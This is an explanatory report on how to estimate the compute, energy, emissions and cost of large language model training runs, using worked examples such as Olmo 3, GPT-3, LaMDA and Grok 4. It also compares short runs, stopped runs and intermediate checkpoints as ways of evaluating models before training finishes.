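# Estimating the compute, energy and carbon of large training runs, and evaluating models on partial runs

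## What a training run uses up, and three ways to evaluate a model before the end

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its abilities come from a training run rather than from rules written by developers. During the run, thousands of specialised chips perform a vast number of calculations on a huge body of text. A large run lasts weeks or months. It uses electricity, money and part of the chips' working life, and generating the electricity usually emits greenhouse gases.

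Developers seldom publish the total compute, energy and carbon of a training run, so outsiders estimate them from disclosed details such as the size of the model and the amount of text. Developers need the same arithmetic before they start, because they can typically afford to train the largest models only once, as *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) points out. The expense is also why developers may evaluate a model after training it on only part of the planned text, either to learn something before they pay for the rest or to avoid paying for it.

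### Pre-training, one token at a time

The model processes most of the text during pre-training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the initial and most compute-intensive stage of development. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model is a fixed sequence of calculations with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows.

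The loss is the model's average error on this task, so lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. The loss is 1.39 for a probability of one quarter, 0.69 for one half, and zero for one.

After each batch of tokens, the software works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the loss, and makes those changes. This update is called a step. The learning rate sets how large the changes are, and developers vary it during a run according to a learning-rate schedule. Olmo 3 is an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. To pre-train its 32-billion-parameter version, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) used about 8 million tokens per step, which makes well over 600,000 steps for 5.5 trillion tokens. They raised the learning rate over the first 2,000 steps, then lowered it along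 a cosine curve towards a tenth of its peak.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) notes that a conventional cosine schedule ties the learning rate to a stopping point chosen in advance, so extending the run changes the schedule. The developer must therefore set the token budget, the number of tokens the model will train on, before the first step. These budgets have grown considerably. Most of the large models that Hoffmann and colleagues listed in 2022 were trained on around 300 billion tokens, while their own model, Chinchilla, was trained on 1.4 trillion.

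During the run, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of all the model's parameters. Engineers can restart from a checkpoint after a crash, and anyone who has one can test the model as it was at that point. After pre-training, developers usually refine the model further on narrower data and with feedback on its answers, a stage called post-training.

### Why half the tokens cost about half as much

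The work per token hardly changes from the beginning of a run to the end. The first token and the trillionth pass through the same parameters and require the same arithmetic. Hoffmann and colleagues accordingly treat compute as a function of only two quantities, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, with the approximation

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The result is in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, and N counts only these active parameters. With N fixed, halving the number of tokens halves the FLOP.

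Measured speeds roughly support this. Ettinger and colleagues report 1,960 tokens per second on each GPU (the type of chip most developers train on) for the 32-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 5.5 trillion tokens take about 780,000 GPU-hours, and half as many tokens take 390,000. The real run took roughly 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024, or about 977,000 GPU-hours, because crashes and other engineering problems kept the cluster below full speed. Such problems don't occur in proportion to the number of tokens, so half the tokens will take only approximately half the GPU-hours.

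A model's accuracy improves more slowly as training continues, while compute keeps growing in proportion to the number of tokens. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 10 billion to 320 billion tokens and tested them on everyday-reasoning and science questions. Their model with 1 billion parameters rose from roughly 46 per cent correct at 20 billion tokens to 52 per cent at 80 billion, then gained less than one point from the next 80 billion, which doubled the compute. The point at which accuracy levels off depends on the size of the model, and the larger one in the study kept improving for somewhat longer.

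### From compute to emissions

Estimating a training run's footprint means converting compute to chip-hours, chip-hours to energy, and energy to emissions. The financial cost is also estimated from the chip-hours.

- chip-hours = compute ÷ (peak speed of the chip in FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)
- energy = chip-hours × average power per chip × server overhead × PUE
- emissions = energy × carbon intensity
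- money = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

A chip-hour is one chip reserved for one hour. Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic, about 41 per cent for the larger Olmo 3 model. Server overhead covers the processors, memory and fans around the chips. PUE (power usage effectiveness) covers the building, and is the data centre's total energy divided by the energy of its computing equipment. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts FLOP to dollars this way, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) converts chip power to carbon.

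Morrison and colleagues had an advantage over most estimators, since two of them work at the institute that built Olmo 3 and the team could measure the GPUs' power draw directly. They count about 1.05 million GPU-hours for pre-training the 32-billion-parameter model, roughly 7 per cent more than the reported days imply, and 1,423 megawatt-hours of data-centre energy. To get the energy figure, they multiply the GPUs' consumption by 1.74 for the servers and 1.2 for the building, which slightly more than doubles it. Generating the Texas data centre's electricity emitted 0.332 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. In the table below, the chip-hours and energy for the full run are theirs. The other figures follow by multiplication, at the price of $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues use.

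| | 5.5 trillion tokens | 2.75 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 1.05 million | 0.53 million |
| Energy | 1,423 MWh | about 710 MWh |
| Emissions | about 470 tCO2e | about 235 tCO2e |
| Chip rental | $2.1 million | about $1.05 million |

The unit tCO2e measures greenhouse gases as the tonnes of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect. The right-hand column holds only if the shorter run uses the same chips in the same data centre on the same electricity. Each line is a multiple of the one before, so if the estimate of chip-hours is a fifth too high, the estimates of energy, emissions and cost will be a fifth too high as well.

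Olmo 3 is a small run by current standards. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky estimates that recent frontier training runs use around 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times as much as Olmo 3, and compares the energy used in the final training of xAI's Grok 4 with what a town of 4,000 Americans consumes in a year.

A smaller token budget saves compute only in pre-training. Post-training the reasoning version of the 32-billion-parameter model took Morrison and colleagues' institute nearly 97,000 further GPU-hours, which fewer pre-training tokens would not in themselves have reduced. A larger omission is development compute, which is everything the developer computes before and around the final run that produces the released model, including experiments, failed runs and models that never come out. Development usually takes more compute than the final run. It took 82.2 per cent of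 the GPU-hours Morrison and colleagues counted for Olmo 3, and Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for only 9.6 to 22.6 per cent of research compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

### Short runs, stopped runs and intermediate checkpoints

A partial run is any training on fewer tokens than the full budget, after which someone evaluates the model. Google, for example, published evaluations of its mixture-of-experts model GLaM at 280 billion and 600 billion tokens. But "the model at 280 billion tokens" can mean quite different models. Suppose a developer has a budget of 1 trillion tokens and wants to know how good the model is at 250 billion.

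The developer can plan a run of 250 billion tokens from the start, which is called a short run. The learning rate rises, falls and reaches its minimum at the 250-billionth token, producing a finished model with a small budget. A short run of this size uses about a quarter of the full run's compute. Nearly all the models in Qi and colleagues' study are short runs, since the team gave every budget its own complete schedule.

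Alternatively, the developer can set the run up for the full trillion tokens and stop it at 250 billion. This also uses about a quarter of the compute, but the run ends in the middle of its schedule. On a cosine curve that falls to a tenth of the peak, the learning rate is still about 87 per cent of the peak at that point. Developers often add a cooldown, a last phase in which they lower the learning rate towards zero. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the predecessor of Olmo 3, describes how the team stopped the 7-billion-parameter model at 4 trillion tokens of a 5-trillion-token schedule and then moved it to a closing stage on other data. Earlier experience had suggested that a linear decay to zero could replace the last part of the cosine curve with little loss. Similarly, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) kept a 1-billion-parameter model on the schedule of a much longer run for 90,000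 steps and then lowered the learning rate to zero by step 100,000.

The developer can also let the run continue to 1 trillion tokens and test an intermediate checkpoint, the copy of the model saved at 250 billion. This saves no compute, since the full run goes ahead, but it adds very little compute for a developer who was going to finish the run anyway. It is also the method most accessible to outsiders. Ettinger and colleagues released all the intermediate checkpoints of Olmo 3, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses published checkpoints from the OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia families, about twenty per model from the first trillion tokens, to trace the order in which abilities appear.

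The three forms can give different scores for the same model at the same token count, mainly because the learning rate is at a different point in its schedule. But a run stopped without a cooldown has, in principle, the same parameters as an intermediate checkpoint from an identical run, so the two get the same score unless a cooldown is added.

Qi and colleagues trained models on 20 billion and 40 billion tokens, each with a complete schedule, and compared them with checkpoints saved at the same token counts from a run of 160 billion. The difference was slight on reasoning and science questions. At 40 billion tokens the short run scored 49.38 per cent and the checkpoint 49.06, a gap small enough to be noise. The team then gave every model the same brief post-training and tested it on the easiest problems of MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, allowing sixteen attempts at each.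 The short run found at least one correct answer on 17.96 per cent of these problems and the checkpoint on 9.38 per cent. The short run scored higher on all ten measures in the comparison. These are small models with low marks in mathematics, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a large one. Still, a reader who saw only the reasoning and science scores would have concluded that the choice between a short run and a checkpoint made no difference.

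Token counts can mislead when learning-rate schedules differ. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), a study of models that fill in blanked-out text instead of predicting the next token, evaluated several models with half a billion parameters after 2,000 steps. For some of them, the software had planned a schedule of more than 20 million steps, so the learning rate was still rising and stood at just under 10 per cent of its peak. Others had a schedule of exactly 2,000 steps, so their learning rate had finished decaying. The appendix calls these "two different optimization problems at the same step count". Anyone reproducing one of the results has to match the planned length of the run as well as the number of steps.

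## Estimate the compute

The estimate of 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Olmo 3 is the number of parameters times the number of training tokens times six. Compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by working out how many operations the chips performed in the time they ran. The two methods use different facts, so each can check the other when a developer publishes enough for both, but developers often publish too little for either. In the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), only 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023 have a known compute value. Much of the published method comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large database of AI models.

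### Counting from the model

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying numbers by parameters and adding up the products. Each layer does this to a list of numbers for each token and passes the resulting list to the next layer. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. This computation is called the forward pass, and it ends with the probabilities for the next token.

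In the backward pass, the software works from the loss back through the layers to find out how each parameter should change. At every layer it calculates how the loss depends on each parameter, and also how the loss depends on each number the layer took in, which it needs in order to continue to the layer before. Each of these calculations costs roughly as much as the forward pass, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, so the backward pass takes about 4 FLOP per parameter. Changing the parameters takes some further arithmetic, but the software does that only once per step, after millions of tokens, and estimators usually ignore it. The total is

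compute ≈ (2 + 4) × N × D = 6 × N × D

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, set out this calculation for GPT-3, the OpenAI model they were introducing. GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

OpenAI's figure is 3.14 × 10²³ because it uses the unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters. The match shows that the arithmetic is right, but it doesn't confirm the rule, because OpenAI calculated its figure with the same rule instead of measuring it.

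Published totals can differ by a factor of two depending on how researchers count operations. Some count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, because chips can carry out both in a single instruction. Epoch AI counts them as two, as chip makers usually do when stating peak speeds.

### Where the factor of six goes wrong

D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. If a developer passes the same text through the model four times, its tokens count four times. A published dataset may be much larger than the part used for training.

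The rule also omits part of the compute for attention, the calculation that relates each token to the others in its sequence. Brown and colleagues ignored this part because it typically took less than 10 per cent of the compute in the models they were comparing, but it grows with sequence length. By Epoch AI's formula for an attention layer, it adds about 3 per cent for GPT-3, whose sequences were 2,048 tokens long, and would add about 44 per cent for the same design with sequences sixteen times as long.

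For small models, the rule can instead overestimate compute. The first transformer, the 2017 design on which nearly all large language models build, had 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens, for which the rule gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, adds up the layers one by one and arrives at 6.97 × 10¹⁸. Nearly all of the gap comes from some 60 million parameters in the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, because looking up an entry in a table takes no arithmetic. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, these tables hold too small a share of the parameters to matter.

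For some older designs, estimators disagree about how many FLOP to count per parameter per token. One example is the encoder-decoder model, in which one half processes the input and the other half generates the output. Brown and colleagues assumed that each token uses only half of such a model's parameters, so they counted 3 FLOP. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates training emissions from published descriptions of models, uses 7. This choice alone can make two careful estimates of the same model differ by more than a factor of two.

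The most important correction for current models is to count only the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts design. Its layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 40 billion are used for every token and 960 billion belong to the experts, and the router picks one expert in sixteen. The active parameters are 40 + 960 ÷ 16 = 100 billion, so training on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 1 trillion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times too much.

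*Hugging Carbon* multiplies its results for mixture-of-experts models by a further 1.5 to cover routing and other overheads. This factor accounts for lost time more than for extra arithmetic, so an estimator who applies it and also assumes low utilisation for the same run may count the same delays twice.

### Counting from the chips

The second method needs no knowledge of the model:

compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

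Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, published all four quantities for Google's dialogue model of that name. They trained it on 1,024 TPU-v3 chips, a type that Google designs for its own data centres, for 57.7 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 123 teraFLOP/s (123 trillion operations per second), and utilisation was 56.5 per cent. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

1,024 × (57.7 × 86,400) × (123 × 10¹²) × 0.565 = 3.55 × 10²³ FLOP

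This is slightly more than GPT-3. The paper gives every quantity needed, but the calculation can still go wrong. One passage states that the team "achieved 123 TFLOPS/sec with 56.5% FLOPS utilization", and a reader could take 123 for the speed actually reached and leave out the utilisation, which would give 6.28 × 10²³ FLOP. The section on energy multiplies the two figures, which shows that 123 is the speed before utilisation is applied.

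LaMDA also shows why a second method is useful. The largest version has 137 billion parameters and the dataset contains 2.81 trillion tokens, so one pass over the dataset would take 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about six and a half times the hardware estimate of 3.55 × 10²³ FLOP. Utilisation can't explain the gap, because even at peak speed the chips could have completed only 27 per cent of a pass. The model must have trained on part of the dataset, and dividing the hardware estimate by 6 × 137 billion suggests about 430 billion tokens, or 15 per cent. Putting the full dataset size into the formula would therefore have overestimated the compute.

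Peak speed depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Denain and Wu use 989 teraFLOP/s for Nvidia's H800 chip with 16-bit numbers and 1,513 with 8-bit numbers. Developers don't always state the format. Epoch AI cites MedBERT, a medical language model that trained for a week on one GPU. Its developers did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits, and those two details alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

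### How much depends on utilisation

Chips fall short of their peak speed mainly because they spend time waiting. Memory supplies numbers more slowly than the chip can multiply them, thousands of chips have to exchange results over a network, and the work never divides perfectly among them. Epoch AI has collected values for large runs, including 25 per cent of peak speed for GPT-3, 56.5 per cent for LaMDA and up to 62 per cent for GSPMD, the Google technique that LaMDA's team used to divide the work among its chips. A team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that was trying to get the most out of its chips reached 43 to 52 per cent. Epoch AI's guide gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs.

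Denain and Wu assumed less, 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training, because the H800 matches the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 but has slower connections to memory and to other chips. For reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, they assumed 5 to 20 per cent in the main text of their article and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix, without explaining the difference.

Suppose an outsider knows that a developer ran 2,000 H800s for 60 days, or 2.88 million chip-hours. At their peak 16-bit speed, the chips would perform 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table gives the estimates under Denain and Wu's assumptions.

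| Work on the chips | Utilisation | Low estimate (FLOP) | High estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 15–35% | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning, main text | 5–20% | 5.1 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning, appendix | 1–10% | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |

For pre-training, the high estimate is 2.3 times the low one, even though the outsider knew the chips and the dates exactly. Denain and Wu treat the ends of this range as the 10th and 90th percentiles, so they expect the true value to lie outside it about one time in five. They also assume that utilisation depends largely on market conditions at the time, so each of their 50,000 simulated draws uses one value for every model. On that assumption, a wrong guess about utilisation does not average out when someone adds up many runs.

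Because of this uncertainty, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model when it has enough information. Estimating energy or cost still requires a utilisation figure, because both depend on chip-hours. Pre-training GPT-3 on H800s would take about 250,000 chip-hours at 35 per cent utilisation and about 590,000 at 15 per cent.

Utilisation also depends on which hours are counted. For Olmo 3 it was 41 per cent while training was under way, but nearer 33 per cent over all the hours the developer reserved, including those lost to crashes. Multiplying reserved hours by the speed measured during training would therefore overstate the compute by about a quarter.

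### Reinforcement learning adds compute that the formula misses

In pre-training, D is a fixed quantity of existing text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a second stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Typically the model writes several answers to a problem, software scores them, and an update makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model must generate the tokens in these answers before learning from them, so each one takes more compute than a token of pre-training text.

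Generating an answer takes a forward pass, or 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Many methods also run the answer through a reference model, usually a frozen earlier copy that limits how far the updates move the model, which takes another 2. The update takes the usual 6. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts all three, for a total of 10 FLOP per parameter per token.

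Other papers count differently. *Neural Thickets* (2026) gets 8 for GRPO, a widely used method, because it includes only one forward pass by the model in training. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) also gets 8, but it counts the writing and the update in full and leaves out the reference model. For PPO, an older method that trains an additional model to predict the scores, *Neural Thickets* gets 14.

These figures exclude answers that the developer discards. If the model needs ten attempts to produce one correct answer and the update uses only that one, generating the attempts takes 20 FLOP per parameter for each token used in training, as the formula in *Reuse your FLOPs* implies. The update brings the total to 26. The number of updates is therefore a poor guide to the compute. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) notes that two runs in its experiments can use different amounts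 of compute even with the same number of updates, and it tracks four separate token totals instead.

Reinforcement learning accounts for a larger share of chip-hours than of FLOP because it runs at lower utilisation. Pre-training the model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the model then writes and learns from 1 trillion tokens of answers, at 10 FLOP per parameter per token, reinforcement learning adds 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth as much. On H800s, pre-training takes about 6.7 million chip-hours at 25 per cent utilisation, and reinforcement learning takes another 5.6 million at 5 per cent. An estimate from the pre-training formula alone would miss about 14 per cent of the total FLOP and 45 per cent of the chip time.

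The size of this stage varies widely. For Olmo 3, all of post-training took less than a tenth as many GPU-hours as pre-training. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a general shift at OpenAI from ever more pre-training to large amounts of reinforcement learning, which produced o1, o3 and GPT-5. Cursor, a coding software company, said that post-training its model Composer 1.5 took more compute than pre-training the base model it was built on. Cursor gave no figure in FLOP, and this report relies on a secondary source, Digital Applied (2026), for the statement.

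Developers rarely publish how many answers their models wrote, how long the answers were or how many they discarded. For a recent model, therefore, 6 × N × D, with D as the number of pre-training tokens, is best treated as a lower bound. Training compute figures in published databases need the same caution. Epoch AI's database, for example, records the compute used to fine-tune an existing model in a separate column.

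### When the developer discloses nothing

Outsiders then work from whatever information has come out about the run. The hardware method still applies if someone knows roughly which cluster the developer used and for how long. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, rests on second-hand reports of the chips and the duration. A reported training cost can also be used, because dividing it by the rental price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours. In its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI uses comments from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and estimates between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range.

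Without any such clue, Epoch AI infers the compute from how well the model performs, a procedure it calls imputation:

1. Collect scores on several standard tests for the model in question and for models whose compute is known.
2. For each test, fit an S-shaped curve that relates score to training compute among the known models.
3. Find the point on each curve that matches the score of the model in question, and read off the compute.
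4. Take the median of the results across all the tests.

Epoch AI tested this method by leaving out models with known compute one at a time, fitting the curves to the rest and estimating the missing one. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Qwen-2 was 3.4 × 10²⁴, close to the true 3.0 × 10²⁴, but the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10²⁴ when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. The test covered only models whose developers disclosed their compute, and the method may be more or less accurate for models whose developers did not.

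Imputation from curves fitted to older models overestimates the compute of newer ones, because developers keep finding ways to get the same scores with less compute. Epoch AI tried to limit this bias by using only known models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, and it declined to impute a value for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model came out later than the others. It also excluded reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem at length before answering and may show a different relationship between compute and scores. Reasoning models are now the norm at the frontier, so the method covers few of the models people most want to know about.

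Epoch AI's guide attaches one of three labels to every estimate in its database, each with a 90 per cent interval:

| Label | Typical basis | Interval | For an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Reported figures, or a guess at utilisation only | within a factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | Further details missing | within a factor of 10 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | Plausible ranges for time and hardware | within a factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

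Intervals this wide are good enough to distinguish a frontier model from a small one, but often not to determine whether a model is above a particular threshold. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold in the EU's AI Act, and another 22 that it thinks are below it but can't confidently rule out.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind its Claude models, and that most of those it released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some of them considerably less. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Estimates based on performance can be expected to be too high when algorithms improve. The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.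 It is only a partial check on outside estimates, because it is an upper bound and covers only most of the models. In a reply there, the commenter Vladimir_Nesov points out that the largest Claude models of the year may have used more.

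## Convert compute into energy and money

Estimates of energy and cost both start from the chip-hours. For energy, the formula is

energy = chip-hours × average chip power × server overhead × PUE

### The factors in the formula

Average chip power is the electricity one chip draws, averaged over the whole run. Developers seldom publish it, so outsiders usually start from the manufacturer's listed thermal design power (TDP), which is roughly the most the chip draws at full load. For the server version of Nvidia's H100, the TDP is 700 watts. They then multiply the TDP by the average share of it that chips draw during training. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses 75 per cent for GPUs and 43 per cent for Google's TPUs. Applying the GPU figure to a run on TPUs would overstate the energy by about three quarters.

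Server overhead is the power of all the computing equipment, including chips and network switches, divided by the power of the chips alone. For PUE, the factor for the building, Cottier and colleagues assume 1.1 for data centres run by the largest cloud companies and 1.25 for others. Epoch AI's guide to its database of GPU clusters cites a US report with 2023 averages of 1.14 for specialised AI data centres and 1.43 for all data centres in the country.

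The line between server overhead and PUE is not always clear. An air-cooled Nvidia server has its own fans, so a meter on the server includes their energy in the total for computing equipment. Liquid cooling can shift some of that work to the building's pumps and chillers. Two data centres that use the same energy for the same job can therefore have different PUEs.

### Grok 4, step by step

Epoch AI used this formula for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. It estimated that training took 246 million H100-hours, based on what was known about the previous model, Grok 3, and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up since.

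| Step | Multiply by | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at rated power | 246 million hours × 0.7 kW | 172 GWh |
| Rest of the computing equipment | 2.03 | 350 GWh |
| Cooling and power losses | 1.2 | 420 GWh |
| Average instead of peak draw | about 0.75 | about 310 GWh |

With exactly 0.75, the product is 315 GWh, and Epoch AI gives 310 GWh. The first factor is the least reliable because xAI's public statements about its training runs are often vague. Any error in it changes the energy estimate, and Epoch AI's emissions estimate of roughly 150,000 tonnes, by the same proportion.

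The two overhead factors multiply to 2.03 × 1.2 = 2.44, close to the ratio of 2.5 for the whole industry. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AI chips in the world's data centres had a combined rated power of about 11.8 GW at the end of 2025, and the data centres needed about 29.6 GW to run them.

This is a weaker check than it looks, because the 2.5 is an input to the survey's figure and not a measurement. Epoch AI multiplied the rated power of all the chips sold by 2.5, the overhead it had estimated for data centres with Nvidia's GB200 servers. Its more detailed breakdown for the same servers gives 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for equipment outside the servers and 1.4 for the building at peak load, which again multiply to 2.44. The agreement therefore shows only that Epoch AI's estimates are consistent with one another. A meter on the Colossus data centre,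 where xAI trained Grok 4, might have given a different ratio.

The breakdown also shows how easily an estimator can count overhead twice. It has less overhead in the computing equipment than the Grok 4 estimate (1.53 × 1.14 = 1.74, against 2.03) and more in the building (1.4 against 1.2), so both give a total of about 2.44. Taking the higher number from each gives 2.84, which is 17 per cent too high. Multiplying chip power by 2.5 and then by a PUE also counts the building twice, because the 2.5 already includes it.

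The ratio of 2.5 also describes a data centre running at full power, which a utility has to plan for. Over a whole run the chips draw less than their rated power, and in the Grok 4 estimate the data centre uses only about 1.8 times the energy the chips alone would use at that rating.

### Why rated power misleads

Many published estimates don't use the average power draw. Some researchers multiply GPU-hours by the GPU's rated power, as Meta did for its Llama models. Others use the rated power of the whole server, which is 10.2 kW for a server with eight H100s. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (Newkirk, Fernandez et al., 2025) compares both shortcuts with measurements.

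The dataset combines 116,646 readings from nine training jobs, drawn from two sources. Brookhaven National Laboratory metered a single eight-GPU server every five minutes while it trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and two versions of an image classifier. Sustainable Metal Cloud, a cloud company, published readings taken about every two seconds on clusters of 1 to 64 servers as part of the MLPerf industry benchmark. One of its jobs trained a model the size of GPT-3.

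No job came near the server's 10.2 kW rating. The Llama model on one server had the highest average, 7.79 kW, or 76 per cent of the rating. The GPT-3-sized model on 64 servers averaged 7.67 kW per server. Even a stress test that pushed all the GPUs and processors to their maximum drew a steady 8.4 kW, and an idle server drew 1.8 kW.

The team then fitted a formula that predicts a server's average power from the amount of arithmetic it does. For language models it is

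power in kW = 1.86 + 6.89 × log x ÷ (5.11 + log x)

where x is the number of FLOP each server performs per training step. The 1.86 is the idle power, and the rest climbs quickly at first and then flattens. With logarithms to base 10, a server that performs 10¹⁷ FLOP per step should draw about 7.16 kW, and one that performs ten times as many about 7.23 kW. Once a job keeps the chips busy, then, its size hardly affects the power.

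For each job, the team compared the measured energy with what each method would have predicted from the job's duration.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Rated power of the GPUs | 27% |
| Rated power of the server | 37% |
| Fitted formula | 11% |

Of the two shortcuts, adding up eight GPUs at 700 watts gives 5.6 kW, which is too low because it leaves out the rest of the server, and using the server's rating gives a figure that is too high. Newkirk and colleagues' formula was off by 5.4 per cent on average on four jobs they had not used to fit it. For a hypothetical cluster of 20,000 H100s training for 90 days, their formula gives about 49 GWh for the data centre, while the server rating gives 68 GWh.

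The formula may not hold for the largest runs. The biggest job in the data used 512 GPUs for just under an hour, while commercial developers train on tens of thousands for months. The final fit also leaves out one of the image classifiers, whose small batches kept the GPUs only 36 per cent busy while the server drew 4.6 kW. So the formula describes jobs that use their chips well and would overestimate a badly tuned one.

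These measurements allow a rough check on Epoch AI's energy estimate for Grok 4. At 7.79 kW per server and a PUE of 1.2, one H100-hour takes 1.17 kWh. Epoch AI's estimate is equivalent to 1.26 kWh per H100-hour, and the GPU power that Morrison and colleagues logged while pre-training the larger Olmo 3 model gives about 1.36 kWh. These three values are within about 16 per cent of one another, whereas most estimates of chip-hours differ considerably more. Using the server's rated power instead of its measured draw would raise the first figure to 1.53 kWh.

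The estimates agree more closely on the total than on its parts. The Olmo 3 figures imply that the GPUs averaged about 650 watts, or 93 per cent of their rating, well above the usual 75 per cent. Newkirk and colleagues' 76 per cent, though, is for the whole server, whose rating allows for every component reaching its limit at once. The 75 per cent rule is therefore probably safer for a complete server than for the GPUs inside it. An estimator who has the measured power of the GPUs should not multiply it by 0.75.

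Engineers can calculate the energy use of chips that nobody can meter yet from the hardware design. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) works out which operations the chips perform and how much data moves between them, then adds up the energy of each component. Its predictions for Nvidia's A100 were off by 3.0 to 6.8 per cent, without any fitting to measured jobs. The method requires detailed knowledge of the chip and of how the developer divides the work, so it suits chip designers better than outsiders estimating a run's energy use.

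### Metering part of a run

A developer who can meter the chips needn't wait for the run to end. Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances*, recorded the energy use of 256 A100 GPUs for 8 days while they trained a language model with 6.1 billion parameters. The GPUs used 13.8 MWh. Training to completion would have taken 60 days, so the team had covered about 13 per cent of it, and they scaled up the result:

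13.8 MWh × (60 ÷ 8) = 103.5 MWh

This figure covers only the GPUs. In a separate test of one older GPU in an ordinary server, the team found that the GPU used 74 per cent of the electricity and the processors and memory used the rest. If the same share held for the large model, the servers would need about 140 MWh. The paper cites PUEs from 1.10, for Google's data centres, to a world average of 1.59, which would bring the total to between 154 and 222 MWh. What the estimate includes therefore affects the total more than any likely metering error.

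Multiplying by 60 ÷ 8 assumes that the other 52 days would match the first 8 in number of chips, speed and power draw. The assumption is reasonable for steady pre-training, since the work per token stays constant, but it can fail for several reasons.

Crashes are the most common cause of extra GPU-hours. Olmo 3's pre-training took about 25 per cent more GPU-hours than its measured speed implied, and metering a week without interruptions would have missed the extra hours. The energy these hours add depends on what the chips were doing. If a crash leaves servers idle at 1.8 kW instead of 7.8 kW, 25 per cent more hours add only about 6 per cent to the energy, but 25 per cent to a rental bill. If engineers have to go back to an old checkpoint and repeat the lost steps, the repeated steps use full power.

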